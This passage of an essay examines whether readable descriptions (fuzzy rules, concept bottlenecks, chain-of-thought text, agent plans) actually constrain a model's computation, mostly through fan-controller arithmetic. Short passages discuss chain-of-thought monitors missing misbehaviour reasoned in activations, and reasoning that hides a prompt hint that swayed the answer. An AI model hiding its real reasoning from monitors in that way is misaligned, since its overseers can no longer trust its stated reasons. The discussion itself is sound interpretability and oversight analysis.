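# When a human-readable description of a model does not constrain its computation

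## Readable descriptions and the systems they describe

Many computer models come with a description that people can read, such as a list of if-then rules, a set of named medical findings, a passage of written reasoning, or a plan. People read it to learn how the system reaches its outputs, and some choose one system over another because it has such a description. But the description is only part of the system. The rest may include thousands or billions of numbers that nobody can read, and the output may depend on them as much as on the description.

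A fuzzy system built by Riid and Rüstern (2005) is a clear case of a readable description that does not constrain all of a model's computation. Fuzzy models express knowledge as rules that use everyday words such as "low" and "high". *Identification of Numerically Accurate First-Order Takagi-Sugeno Systems with Interpretable Local Models* describes how they kept a readable primary model and added a secondary model, "essentially a black box", to improve interpolation between the rules. In their experiments, this arrangement balanced accuracy and interpretability better than the methods then in use.

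The rules in such a system are as easy to read as they would be without the second model, but the output depends on both models. Someone who has read the rules knows quite a lot about the output if the second model's correction is always small, but perhaps very little if it can be large. The rules alone don't show how large the correction can be.

The question of whether a surface description binds the underlying computation comes up for image classifiers, language models and software agents. The surface description is the part of a system that its makers offer for people to read. The underlying computation is the set of operations that produce the output, whether or not anyone can read them. The description binds the computation, roughly, when it limits what the system can output.

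### How fuzzy rules produce a number

An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not. A fuzzy set contains things to a degree, from 0 to 1, and the curve that assigns the degree is its membership function. Take a controller that sets the speed of a fan from the temperature x, which runs from 0 to 40 degrees. It has two fuzzy sets, "low" and "high", with these membership functions:

low = (40 − x)/40

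high = x/40

At 30 degrees the temperature is low to degree 0.25 and high to degree 0.75. The controller also has two rules. If the temperature is low, the speed is 20; if the temperature is high, the speed is 80. At 30 degrees both rules apply, each to its own degree, so the controller takes the average of the two speeds and weights each by the degree to which its rule applies:

speed = (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 80) / (0.25 + 0.75) = 65

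At 0 degrees only the "low" rule counts and the speed is 20. At 40 degrees only the "high" rule counts and the speed is 80. In between, the speed rises by 1.5 for every degree, so the two rules amount to the straight line 20 + 1.5x, where x is the number of degrees.

A system of this kind, where each rule ends in a number or a formula and the output is a weighted average, is a Takagi-Sugeno system. The name comes from the two researchers who introduced it in 1985. In the fan controller each rule ends in a fixed number. In the "first-order" systems that Riid and Rüstern worked on, each rule ends in a linear formula in the inputs, and Kahl and Kroll accordingly describe Takagi-Sugeno models as a weighted superposition of local linear models. (In the other main family, Mamdani systems, a rule ends in another fuzzy label, such as "the speed is high", and the system has to turn the combined labels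 back into a number.)

In *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, Alonso, Castiello and Mencar separate two levels in any such model. The upper level contains the rules, in words. The lower level contains the membership functions and the arithmetic that combines them, and it determines how the model behaves. For the fan, the description is the two if-then sentences, and the computation is the two curves and the average. Anyone can read both levels here because the only curves are two straight lines, but an engineer could bend either line without changing the sentences. Alonso and colleagues point out that the choice of curve for a label is in principle arbitrary, as long as the same label always gets the same curve. A reader needs what they call cointension, meaning that the curve for "low" and the reader's own idea of a low temperature should pick out similar temperatures.

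Real rule sets leave more of the computation unspecified. Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, gives eight rules that an expert wrote for dyeing polyester. One is "if temp is high and conc is low, then K/S is medium", where "conc" is the concentration of the dye and K/S is the colour yield. Before these rules can be used to compute anything, someone has to make choices that the rules don't specify. They have to give every label a curve, pick an operation for "and" and another for "then", and decide how to feed measurements into the system and how to get a number out. When the expert makes these choices, the model probably stays close to what the expert had in mind. Often, however, an algorithm fits the curves to data to make predictions accurate, regardless of what the labels mean. Under the heading "The myth of interpretability",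 Hüllermeier doubts that the resulting models are any easier to understand than other kinds.

### Concepts, reasoning text and plans

The surface description in a concept bottleneck model is a list of values for named concepts, rather than the rules of a fuzzy system. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents one that grades the severity of knee arthritis from x-rays. A neural network g takes the image x and estimates ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A smaller network f then predicts the grade from those ten estimates alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The unreadable part is mainly g, because a radiologist can see that the model has estimated a bone spur but not what in the image led to the estimate. Developers can train g and f separately, one after the other, or together. If they train them together, they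 have to choose how much weight to give accurate concepts relative to accurate grades. The two-part layout is still in use. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes it as concept detectors followed by a "front-end model" that maps the concepts to a label, with a user able to correct a concept in between.

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on all the text before it. A chain-of-thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such text by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one test question, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered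 9. Wei and colleagues called the chain an "interpretable window" on the model that suggests how it might have reached an answer, but said that a full account of the computation remained an open question. The chain is the surface description, while the underlying computation runs through the activations, the numbers that pass through the network's layers as it produces each piece of text, including the answer.

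The model can use the text in that computation. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information can return to an earlier layer only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. This matters most for reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length in writing before they answer. But it follows only that some of the reasoning on a hard problem is in the text. Other reasoning may stay in the activations, and on an easy problem the model may not need the text at all.

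Programmers who build on the leading commercial models do not see the chain-of-thought itself. OpenAI's API hides the reasoning. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* explains that customers can get at most a summary, which a different model writes and the reasoning model never receives. The summary may well be accurate, but it cannot have influenced the answer, and the chain-of-thought it summarises is already an incomplete record of the activations.

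An agent is a language model that can use tools to open a web page, edit a file or move a robot's arm, and that sees the result of each action before it acts again. Some agents declare a plan first. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a person asks for something that isn't a fruit, and the plan is to find an energy bar, pick it up, find the user and put it down. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to build such agents. A planner writes the plan, and the system hands it to a general-purpose executor, which repeatedly chooses an action and looks at the result. The plan is part of the executor's input at every turn, but nothing in the loop forces the next action to be the next step of the plan. The plan is the surface description, and nobody can read the network that chooses each action. In the paper's experiments, the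 same language model normally fills both roles, which may make the actions more likely to match the plan.

### What people use the descriptions for

People often rely on these descriptions. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 with chain-of-thought in their abstracts, and had GPT-4o sort them by how heavily they rely on the reasoning text. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument would no longer hold if the text did not reflect the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI and 14 of the 37 on autonomous robots. These figures are rough, since GPT-4o judged most papers from excerpts and the medical and robot samples are small, but even half the overall share would be more than a hundred papers.

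Alonso and colleagues list four reasons to want readable rules in fuzzy systems: experts can combine the rules with their own knowledge, interact with the model by changing them, validate them against what the field already knows, and trust the result. Much the same reasons apply to concepts, reasoning text and plans. People use a description to check a system, correct it, predict what it will do, and decide who or what is responsible when it goes wrong.

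The most obvious use of a readable description is checking, and one kind of checking works even if the description had no part in producing the output. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The reasoning text gives the third side as the square root of 169, which is 13 cm, and the perimeter as 30 cm. A reader can verify each line, and if every line is correct, so is the answer, however the model produced it. Some researchers defend reasoning text for this reason. They argue that a textbook argument can help a doctor confirm a diagnosis even if the model copied the diagnosis from a similar case. That seems right for that one diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the system is reliable, because copying may fail on the next patient and the argument will look just as good. Similarly, an expert can confirm that a set of fuzzy rules matches what the field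 knows, but if something other than the rules determines the output, the system can still be wrong.

Korbak and colleagues argue for a weaker kind of check, in which automated monitors read the reasoning of AI systems for signs of intended misbehaviour. They argue that an incomplete record of the reasoning is good enough for this purpose. Finding a plan to cheat is useful evidence, but finding nothing is much less informative, since a model may be able to do the same reasoning in its activations. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn against a false sense of safety.

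A user can correct a system by editing its description only if the output changes with the edit. In the fan controller, changing the speed in the "high" rule from 80 to 60 lowers the speed at 30 degrees from 65 to 50. In the knee model, Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten estimated findings with the true values from the dataset's labels, and the typical error in the grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar test on an image classifier that works from a written caption. Adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy on a set of often-confused flower images from 60.6% to 72.8%. The added concept came from the correct class, so the gain is weak evidence of how well an unaided user would do, but it does show that the classifier responds to its caption.

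Koh and colleagues also describe designs in which correction fails. If a network estimates the findings and the grade separately from the image, a radiologist who overwrites a finding will see no change in the grade, even if the findings are accurate, because the grade doesn't depend on them. They found a subtler failure in a version of the knee model whose two parts they had trained together with little weight on the concepts. The grade depended on the ten values, but those values had drifted from what their names mean, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

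People can rely on a system in cases they have not tried if they can predict what it will do. Someone who knows the fan's rules and curves can work out that it will run at 35 when the temperature is 10. Someone who has read the reasoning about the triangle will expect legs of 8 and 15 to give a perimeter of 40. If the system actually computes its answers another way, these predictions hold only where that method happens to agree with the description. It probably will on familiar cases, but predictions are most useful for unusual ones. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) raises this problem for programming agents, noting that unless someone checks whether an agent followed its plan, nobody can tell whether its solution came from sound strategy or from something like test material that had leaked into the training data. An agent that succeeded because of such a leak gives no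 reason to expect success on a new problem, however sensible its plan looks.

A description can improve prediction without explaining anything. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) discusses language models that learn to predict people's risky choices and write out reasoning as they do so. Even if the reasoning text helps the model predict a decision, it may not explain that decision.

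Responsibility depends on the description too. In medicine, as Alonso and colleagues note, a human expert is ultimately responsible for the decision, and the readable rules are there to show the expert how the system arrived at its advice. If a doctor approves a diagnosis because of its stated reasons, but those reasons did not produce it, the doctor is answerable for a process they never saw. Engineers tracing a fault face a similar difficulty. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the reasoning text reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust the text will look for a failure to detect the cyclist and miss the fault in the classifier.

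## What it takes for a description to constrain a computation

A description constrains a computation to the extent that people can predict the system from the description and correct the system by editing the description. These two conditions should have separate names because a system can meet one and fail the other.

A description can help predict a system's output only if it restricts that output. It does so for a given input if, with the description held fixed, at least one output is impossible under every version of the unreadable part that the design permits. A finished controller produces exactly one speed at each temperature, so it trivially excludes all the others. But a reader who can't inspect part of the system doesn't know which permitted version is inside, so they can exclude only the outputs that all of those versions exclude.

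Correcting a model through its description requires the description to be responsive, meaning that when someone edits it and leaves everything else alone, the output changes as an ordinary reading of the edit would suggest. If lowering the speed in the "high" rule made the fan run faster, the output would depend on the rules, but nobody could use them to control the fan. Readers can tell from the words alone that this edit should slow the fan on a hot day, and they can work out by how much if they also know the membership functions.

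### An unreadable term in the fan controller

Without any unreadable part, the fan's speed at temperature x is R(x) = 20 + 1.5x. Now add the output of a network that nobody can read, g(x):

y = R(x) + g(x)

If g can be any function at all, the rules exclude nothing. Take any behaviour an engineer might want from the fan, f(x), and set g(x) = f(x) − R(x). The output is then

y = R(x) + f(x) − R(x) = f(x)

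and the rules have cancelled out. Suppose the engineer wants the fan to slow down as the room warms, from 80 at 0 degrees to 20 at 40 degrees, so that f(x) = 80 − 1.5x. The term that achieves this is g(x) = 60 − 3x. The rule on display still gives a speed of 80 for a high temperature, and the fan at 40 degrees runs at 20. Nothing in the argument depends on these particular rules, so writing better rules, or more of them, would not help. Nor does anyone have to intend the result. If an algorithm fits g to data after the rules are in place, the function with the smallest error is f − R, where f is whatever pattern the data contain.

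How tightly the rules constrain the fan's speed depends on the limit on g. If g never exceeds 5 in size, the speed at 30 degrees lies between 60 and 70, whatever else the network does. The fan must then run faster at 30 degrees than at 20, where the speed lies between 45 and 55, but it may not run faster at 30 than at 25, where the speed can reach 62.5. With a limit of 60 instead of 5, the speed at 30 degrees could be anything from 5 to 125, and the rules would be nearly useless for prediction.

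An engineer can build in the limit by clipping g to between -5 and 5, and then it holds at every temperature. If someone instead runs the finished network at many temperatures and reports that g never went above 5, g could still exceed 5 at a temperature they didn't test.

The output can respond to edits in the description as predicted even when g has no limit. Suppose that g(30) = −50, so that the fan runs at 15 where the rules give 65. Changing the "80" in the "high" rule to "60" still lowers the speed by 15, from 15 to 0. This is exactly the change the rules predict, even though they get the actual speed badly wrong. Showing that the output moves the right way when somebody edits a description is therefore no evidence that the description limits the output. The response also depends on keeping g fixed. If the engineer refits g to the old data after the edit, g(30) rises by 15 to −35 and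 the speed goes back to 15.

### Readable, plausible, accurate, faithful

Readability scores and judgments of how plausible the rules sound cannot distinguish a fan with no g from one whose behavior g changes completely. Predictive fit, the agreement between the rules and the recorded speeds, is better evidence because a large g would show up in the records, but the records cover only the temperatures that someone has tried.

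Faithfulness is closer to binding but still differs from it. Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another. They set four requirements. Each step should be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion should depend causally on the reasoning. The reasoning should be complete, meaning that it includes every critical cause. It should also be sound, although they relax this requirement because an accurate explanation may have to describe bad reasoning. They accept an idealised causal model and don't require a report of every internal calculation.

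Binding requires less than that. If a fan's g never exceeds 5, its rules bind it quite tightly, even though they leave out something that helps set the speed. An example from Barez and colleagues shows the difference more clearly. They add a line to the triangle problem that falsely gives the sum of 5, 12 and 13 cm as 32 cm. A model may copy the 32 into its last step and conclude that the perimeter is 32 cm without mentioning the added line. In that case, according to Barez and colleagues, the stated steps are not the real reasons for the conclusion. But the text may still bind the answer. If the model takes its answer from the last step, changing 32 to 30 there will change the conclusion. The text misrepresents where the 32 came from, but binding concerns only how the description affects the output.

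### When the description is text

A language model's answer can draw on everything before it, the prompt as well as the reasoning text, so a bypass is available without anyone adding a term. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, represent faithful reasoning as a path P → C → A, in which the prompt P influences the chain-of-thought C and the chain-of-thought influences the answer A. The bypass is a direct arrow from P to A. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, turn the same picture into a definition. In Jia and colleagues' letters, the process is faithful if

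p(A | P, C) = p(A | C)

so that once the text is fixed, the probability of each answer is the same whatever the prompt was. The prompt still matters, because it shapes the text. It just has no other way of reaching the answer. This is the counterpart of a fan with g = 0. A looser standard, like the limit of 5, would be that with the text fixed, changes to the prompt move the answer only rarely or only a little.

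Jia and colleagues divide the requirement into sufficiency, completeness and necessity. Text is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer. The conditional entropy of the answer given the text, H(A | C), measures that uncertainty. It is 2 bits if the text leaves four answers equally likely and 0 if the text determines the answer. Vague, generic or off-topic text fails this test, but text can pass it just by agreeing with an answer that the model reached in some other way.

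Completeness is the property that catches a bypass. Text is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer for someone who has already read the text, or in symbols

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In Jia and colleagues' main example, a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer to match it, while the reasoning text stays nearly the same and never acknowledges the hint. A reader who had only the text could easily guess the wrong answer, and a reader who had also seen the hint would do better.

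Text is necessary if the answer causally depends on it, so that changing the text changes the answer. Text that merely rationalises an answer the model got from the prompt is not necessary. Necessity cannot be established from any number of transcripts without changing the text and checking the answer, because a transcript doesn't show what the model would have answered after a different text.

None of these properties guarantees the others. Jia and colleagues point out that text can be sufficient without being necessary, and necessary while leaving out something in the prompt that also mattered. If a model answers "B" to every question, any text it writes is trivially complete, because there is nothing left to learn about the answer.

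The formula for completeness has another loophole. If the reasoning text opens by repeating the prompt word for word, the prompt adds no information to the text, so I(P; A | C) is exactly zero even if the model ignores the text. The fan has the same problem. Anyone who knows the rules' result, R(x), can work out the temperature x, so the temperature adds no information to that result, whatever g is.

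To close the loophole, an experimenter has to pair texts and prompts that would not normally occur together. Wang and colleagues use two such tests from earlier work. To measure the "controlled direct effect", the experimenter keeps the text and replaces the question. If the answer changes, the question is affecting it other than through the text. To measure the "controlled indirect effect", the experimenter keeps the question and replaces the text with a counterfactual one, and the answer should change.

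An experimenter can test restriction by keeping the text, but testing responsiveness requires both replacing the text and checking which way the answer moved. In the triangle problem, changing the third side in the text from 13 to 14 should make the perimeter 31. An answer of 17 would show that the model depends on the text, but not in a way that lets anyone correct the answer by editing the text.

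Unlike the fan, a language model computes activations at each position of its reasoning text, and it uses them to produce its answer. These activations depend on the prompt as well as the text, so they can carry information from the prompt that the words don't express. Wang and colleagues count such information as passing through the chain-of-thought, and they change the visible text to check whether the words themselves support the answer. But a person reading the text sees only the words, so for that person the hidden information bypasses the description just as much as information that came straight from the prompt.

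### Rules that fit and rules that guide

The distinction between describing behaviour and causing it is much older than language models. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) says that behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule truly describes it, while guiding is "a matter of cause and effect". He imagines two grammars of English that work differently but allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of every boy, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, though neither guides it.

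Quine adds that a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. This requirement makes sense for schoolboys but hardly for a fan, and only the causal part of the distinction applies to machines.

Quine was arguing against a view he attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky, that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar and not another that allows the same sentences. Quine asked what evidence could decide between two such grammars. Speakers' judgements about which sentences are correct can't, because the grammars agree on all of them. Asking speakers whether a sentence "ABC" really divides into "AB" and "C" or into "A" and "BC" doesn't help either, because linguists themselves have not settled what that question means. Deciding between the grammars would require some further disposition in speakers, such as a readiness to accept certain transformations of a sentence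 but not others. The general view is that Chomsky answered this criticism, although King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he did not.

A similar objection applies to the claim that machines follow rules. Any regular system "follows" many rules in the weak sense. As Quine notes, falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies. The fan's two rules give exactly the same speeds as a single rule: start at 80 and subtract 1.5 for every degree below 40. If both descriptions are right at every temperature, it may seem pointless to ask which one the fan really follows.

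Both descriptions contain the number 80 but give it different roles, so an engineer can test which one is correct by changing the 80 in the controller's memory to 60 and running the fan. If the controller works by the two rules, the speed at 0 degrees stays at 20, because only the "low" rule counts there. If it works by the single rule, the speed at 0 degrees falls to 60 − 1.5 × 40 = 0. At 30 degrees, the speed is 50 under the two rules and 45 under the single rule.

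This is the sort of evidence Quine asked for, and engineers can get it more easily than linguists, who can't alter a single rule in a native speaker. But engineers still can't use it to choose between descriptions that predict the same result for every edit anyone can make. They also need some part of the system to correspond to the rule, because otherwise there is nothing to edit. A falling stone has no part that corresponds to the law of falling bodies, so the law fits the stone's motion but does not guide it.

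### What is left when the names are gone

Editing a rule only makes sense if the words in the rule mean something in the system. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that programmers were fooling themselves about this. His essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, ridiculed the practice of naming parts of a program after what the programmer would like the program to do, rather than what it does, according to Paine's (2009) summary of the same name. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics".

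One of McDermott's examples, which Mitchell quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), is a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The name assumes what the researcher was supposed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it carries out some part of understanding. He also thought that the well-known program General Problem Solver should have been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", according to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*.

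The test also works on stored facts. *Truly Part of You*, on the website Read the Sequences, recounts McDermott's criticism of programs that represented "happiness is a state of mind" by linking a label HAPPINESS to a label STATE-OF-MIND. If someone renames the second label G1073, the program holds only the information that happiness is a G1073, which looks much less impressive.

The fan controller does better on the renaming test. Its renamed rules are "if G0 is G1, then 20" and "if G0 is G2, then 80", and they produce the same speeds as before, because the controller never used the words. But an engineer can look up the curve for G1, see that it is highest at 0 degrees and falls steadily as the temperature rises, and put the word "low" back. Nothing in the program would let anyone recover the name STATE-OF-MIND. The renaming test therefore shows whether anything in the program gives a name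 its meaning. Cointension, which is whether that meaning matches a reader's idea of "low", is a separate matter.

Reasoning text needs different handling because a language model computes with the words. Replacing "hypotenuse" with "G0034" throughout the triangle solution would change the activations and might well change the answer. This would show that the word has some effect, but not that the effect is related to triangles.

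Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to the names of tests. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension". When a program beats the human score, the press reports that computers read better than people, although the test covered only a narrow version of the skill. A number called an "interpretability index" may likewise measure less than its name suggests.

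### Hard cases

Sometimes the rules and the bypass agree on every input that anyone has tried. Suppose nobody has yet run two fans above 35 degrees. In the first, g is zero up to 35 degrees and −60 above that. The second gets each speed from a stored table instead of its rules, and the table matches the rules up to 35 degrees. Changing 80 to 60 in the rules has no effect on the second fan, which shows that it doesn't use them. The same edit changes the first fan's speed as the rules predict at every temperature up to 35, and no experiment in that range will reveal a problem. At 36 degrees, the rules give 74 but the first fan runs at 14.

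The rules don't restrict the output in either fan, because nothing limits what g or the table may contain. This is true even though the system has never been wrong, and machine learning often produces situations of this kind. Mitchell describes "shortcut learning", in which a network learns statistical associations that give correct answers on the training data for the wrong reasons, and then makes unpredictable errors in situations that differ from that data.

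A system is harder to judge when either of two routes is enough to produce the output. Suppose a model's reasoning text leads to a perimeter of 30 cm, and the model also remembers the answer from its training data. If an experimenter deletes the text, the answer is still 30. If the experimenter could block the memory instead, the text would still lead to 30. Testing each removal separately would suggest that neither route matters, although removing both would leave the model with no answer.

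We can resolve this by checking what happens when the two routes disagree, which depends on how the system combines them. Suppose the fan's controller has both its rules and a stored table with the same speeds. If the controller uses the table only when the rules are missing, deleting the rules changes nothing, but changing 80 to 60 in the rules still slows the fan. The rules therefore constrain the fan, even though it can run without them. If the table always takes precedence, the same edit has no effect, so the rules don't constrain the fan.

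The controller might also run the fan at whichever speed is higher. Changing 80 to 60 then has no effect, since the table still gives 65, but changing 80 to 100 raises the speed at 30 degrees to 80. These rules are responsive, and restrict the output, in only one direction. The fan never runs slower than the rules require, whatever the table contains, and that may be enough for someone worried only about overheating.

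A description can also be true of a system without affecting what the system does. Suppose someone copies the fan's two rules onto a card and tapes it to the casing. If there is no g, the card is correct at every temperature, and people can predict the fan from it as well as they could from the rules in memory. But changing 80 to 60 on the card has no effect on the fan. Unlike the stored rules, the card doesn't constrain the fan, and it will become wrong if an engineer changes those rules without updating it.

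The card's account of how the fan works is perfectly faithful in the everyday sense, but it fails Barez and colleagues' requirements because someone could negate either rule on the card and the fan would still run at the same speeds. Their requirements suit reasoning text, which is supposed to help produce the answer. They are too strict for a description that only has to describe something else accurately, provided that nobody tries to use it to correct the system.

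A description of a neural network can be true without identifying anything that affects the network's output. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations in one layer and find that it can recover something like the grammatical structure of a sentence. But Sawant and Krejčí (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that finding information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it to produce an output. The model may not use it at all, in which case the layer would contain the sentence's grammar but the grammar would have no influence on the output. To find out, researchers replace the activations in that layer while the model is running and check whether the output changes as their account of the layer predicts.

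## How fuzzy rules come apart from the system's behaviour

The rules of a fuzzy system always take part in its computation, whereas a network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Each rule contributes to the weighted average, and nothing else does unless an engineer adds it. Readers of the rules can still be badly wrong about the output, because the average also depends on the membership functions and any rule weights, all of which an algorithm may have fitted to data.

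### Rules that overlap

Take a Takagi-Sugeno system with one input x, which runs from 0 to 1, and two rules. If x is small, y is −4.5; if x is large, y is 5.5. Both rules apply to some degree everywhere. Their normalised weights, meaning each rule's share of the average, are

small: 0.55 − 0.1x

large: 0.45 + 0.1x

The output is therefore

y = −4.5 × (0.55 − 0.1x) + 5.5 × (0.45 + 0.1x) = x

The system returns its input. Someone who has read the rules would expect an output of about −4.5 when x is 0, but the system outputs 0. Its output never comes close to −4.5 or 5.5. The system still computes every output from the rules. The two shares are always nearly equal, so the two conclusions have to lie far apart for the average to move noticeably.

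Sensible rules produce the same behaviour when they overlap less. If the shares are 1 − x and x, then "small gives 0" and "large gives 1" also produce y = x. Infinitely many other combinations of shares and conclusions also work. For any s above 0 and up to 1, the output is exactly x if the share of the "small" rule is 0.5 + s(0.5 − x) and the conclusions are 0.5 − 1/(2s) and 0.5 + 1/(2s). Setting s to 1 gives the sensible rules, 0.1 gives the misleading ones, and 0.01 gives conclusions of −49.5 and 50.5.

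No amount of input-output data can distinguish these rule sets, since all of them fit perfectly. Baranyi's *Transition Between TS Fuzzy Models and the Associated Convex Hulls* presents a systematic way to derive infinitely many alternative rules for a given Takagi-Sugeno model. Baranyi treats this as a benefit, because engineers can pick the version that suits their later design work. But a reader may learn almost nothing about the system from a single rule without its membership function.

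Overlap also weakens both parts of binding. A reader who knows the two conclusions but not the shares can exclude only outputs below −4.5 or above 5.5, whereas under the sensible rules the same reader can exclude everything outside 0 to 1. As for edits, suppose an engineer lowers the conclusion of the "large" rule by 1. Under the sensible rules, y falls by 1 when x is 1 and doesn't change when x is 0. Under the overlapping rules, y falls by 0.55 when x is 1 and by 0.45 when x is 0, so an edit to the rule for large inputs changes the output for small inputs almost as much as the output for large ones.

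### Local models that fit for the wrong reasons

In a first-order system, each rule ends in a formula, which gives a fitting algorithm even more freedom. Engineers want each formula to be a local linearisation, the straight-line approximation to the real system's behaviour in that rule's region. Some use these formulas to design a separate controller for each region, so a wrong formula has practical consequences.

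Johansen, Shorten and Murray-Smith (2000), in *On the Interpretation and Identification of Dynamic Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Models*, showed that a model can be accurate overall while its local models have little in common with the true local behaviour. They studied systems that change over time, where the model predicts how fast the state is changing. With a single variable v, a local model near the value v₀ has the form

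rate of change = c + a(v − v₀)

At an equilibrium, the constant term c is zero, so the fit depends on the slope a. Far from equilibrium, c can be much larger than a(v − v₀). Suppose v is rising by 10 units a second at v₀. Within half a unit of v₀, the formulas 10 + 0.2(v − v₀) and 10 − 0.2(v − v₀) differ by at most 0.2, or 2% of the rate, so choosing the wrong one barely raises the overall error. But small disturbances grow under the first formula and die away under the second.

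Johansen and colleagues give the example of a swinging pendulum. At one point in its swing, they compared the true linearisation with two alternatives found by trial and error. All three matched the motion well near that point and would have produced fuzzy models of roughly equal accuracy, but the true linearisation described a stable system, while the alternatives described unstable ones.

Even a correct local model can mislead. In one model of a car's speed, the true linearisation at a certain point has a throttle coefficient with the opposite sign to what a driver would expect, so someone who looked only at that coefficient might open the throttle to slow down. At that point the constant term dominates and the throttle hardly matters.

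Johansen and colleagues also proved that, with enough sensibly placed rules, a model made of true linearisations can approximate the system's linearised behaviour as closely as desired. But ordinary least-squares fitting doesn't specifically select such a model. When they fitted the car model to 1,000 noise-free samples, the local models were very inaccurate in regions where the car was speeding up or slowing down, partly because the data included few such moments. Another 1,000 samples with many such moments made the local models more accurate.

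### Rule weights

Some systems give each rule a weight to say how much it should count. If h is the degree to which a rule's condition holds, c its conclusion and α its weight, the output is

y = Σ αhc / Σ αh

where the sums run over all the rules. Weights usually improve accuracy. They also let an algorithm change what a rule does without touching its words.

In *Rule Weights in a Neuro–Fuzzy System with a Hierarchical Domain Partition*, Simiński (2010) reports that Nauck and Kruse objected to rule weights in 1998, arguing that a weight on a rule's conclusion shifts the fuzzy set there and rescales its width. Suppose a fan controller has the rule "if the temperature is high, the speed is fast", where "fast" is a triangle that starts at 60, peaks at 80 and ends at 100. Multiplying the conclusion by 0.5 moves the triangle to between 30 and 50, with its peak at 40, but the displayed rule still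 ends in "fast". Learning can also produce negative weights, and a weight of −0.5 would centre "fast" on a speed of −40.

In the formula above, the weight changes the condition instead. Giving the "high" rule of the original fan a weight of 0.5 lowers the speed at 30 degrees from 65 to 56, as if the curve for "high" rose only half as far. In *Adaptive Rule Weights in Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, Nauck (2000) recommends replacing each weight with a changed fuzzy set, so that people can see the weight's effect, and having algorithms adjust the sets directly. If two rules mention "high" and only one has a weight, the replacement gives "high" two different curves, which breaks the requirement that a label should always have the same curve.

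Ishibuchi and Nakashima drew the opposite conclusion from the same equivalence. If an algorithm can adjust either the weights or the curves, it may as well adjust the weights, which are fewer, and leave the curve for "high" unchanged. Márquez, Márquez and Peregrín (2012), in *A Mechanism to Improve the Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Systems*, explain that Ishibuchi and Nakashima read a weight as a grade of certainty, which in their view doesn't hurt comprehension much.

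They have a point if people see the weight next to the rule. But "certainty" is a poor name for the weight, which matters only relative to the weights of other rules that apply at the same time. At 40 degrees only the "high" rule applies, so its weight cancels out of the formula and the fan runs at 80 whether the weight is 1 or 0.01.

In *Adaptability, interpretability and rule weights in fuzzy rule-based systems* (2014), Riid and Rüstern side with Nauck and Kruse and argue that rule weights "seriously compromise interpretability". They had shown in *Interpretability, Interpolation and Rule Weights in Linguistic Fuzzy Modeling* (2011) that a simpler model can absorb various weighting schemes without losing information.

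Simiński replies that the equivalence doesn't hold in every system. In some, a rule with weight w whose condition holds to degree F has an influence of wF(1 − F/2). When F is 1, halving the weight leaves an influence of 0.25w, while halving F leaves 0.375w. A weight in such a system is therefore not just a rescaled condition, and Simiński concludes that the model stays interpretable. This seems too strong, because a reader still needs the weights to predict the output. Besides, the system Simiński describes uses a different formula, wF/2, in which halving w has the same effect as halving F.

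As a practical compromise, Márquez and colleagues propose an algorithm that deletes rules whose weights are close to 0 and keeps rules whose weights are close to 1 but drops those weights, which leaves fewer weights to read.

### Tuning the curves after naming them

Designers often let an expert write the rules and an algorithm fit the curves. Hüllermeier notes that engineers have done this successfully for the polyester-dyeing model. A common fitting method, gradient descent, changes each setting p of each curve a little at a time:

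new p = old p − η × ∂E/∂p, where E = ½(y − target)²

Here η is the step size and ∂E/∂p is how fast the error grows as p increases. The calculation doesn't use the curve's name.

The fan controller shows how far this could go. Keep its two rules, "low gives 20" and "high gives 80", and suppose the data call for some speed f(x) between 20 and 80 at each temperature. The system fits the data perfectly if the curves are

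high = (f(x) − 20)/60

low = 1 − high

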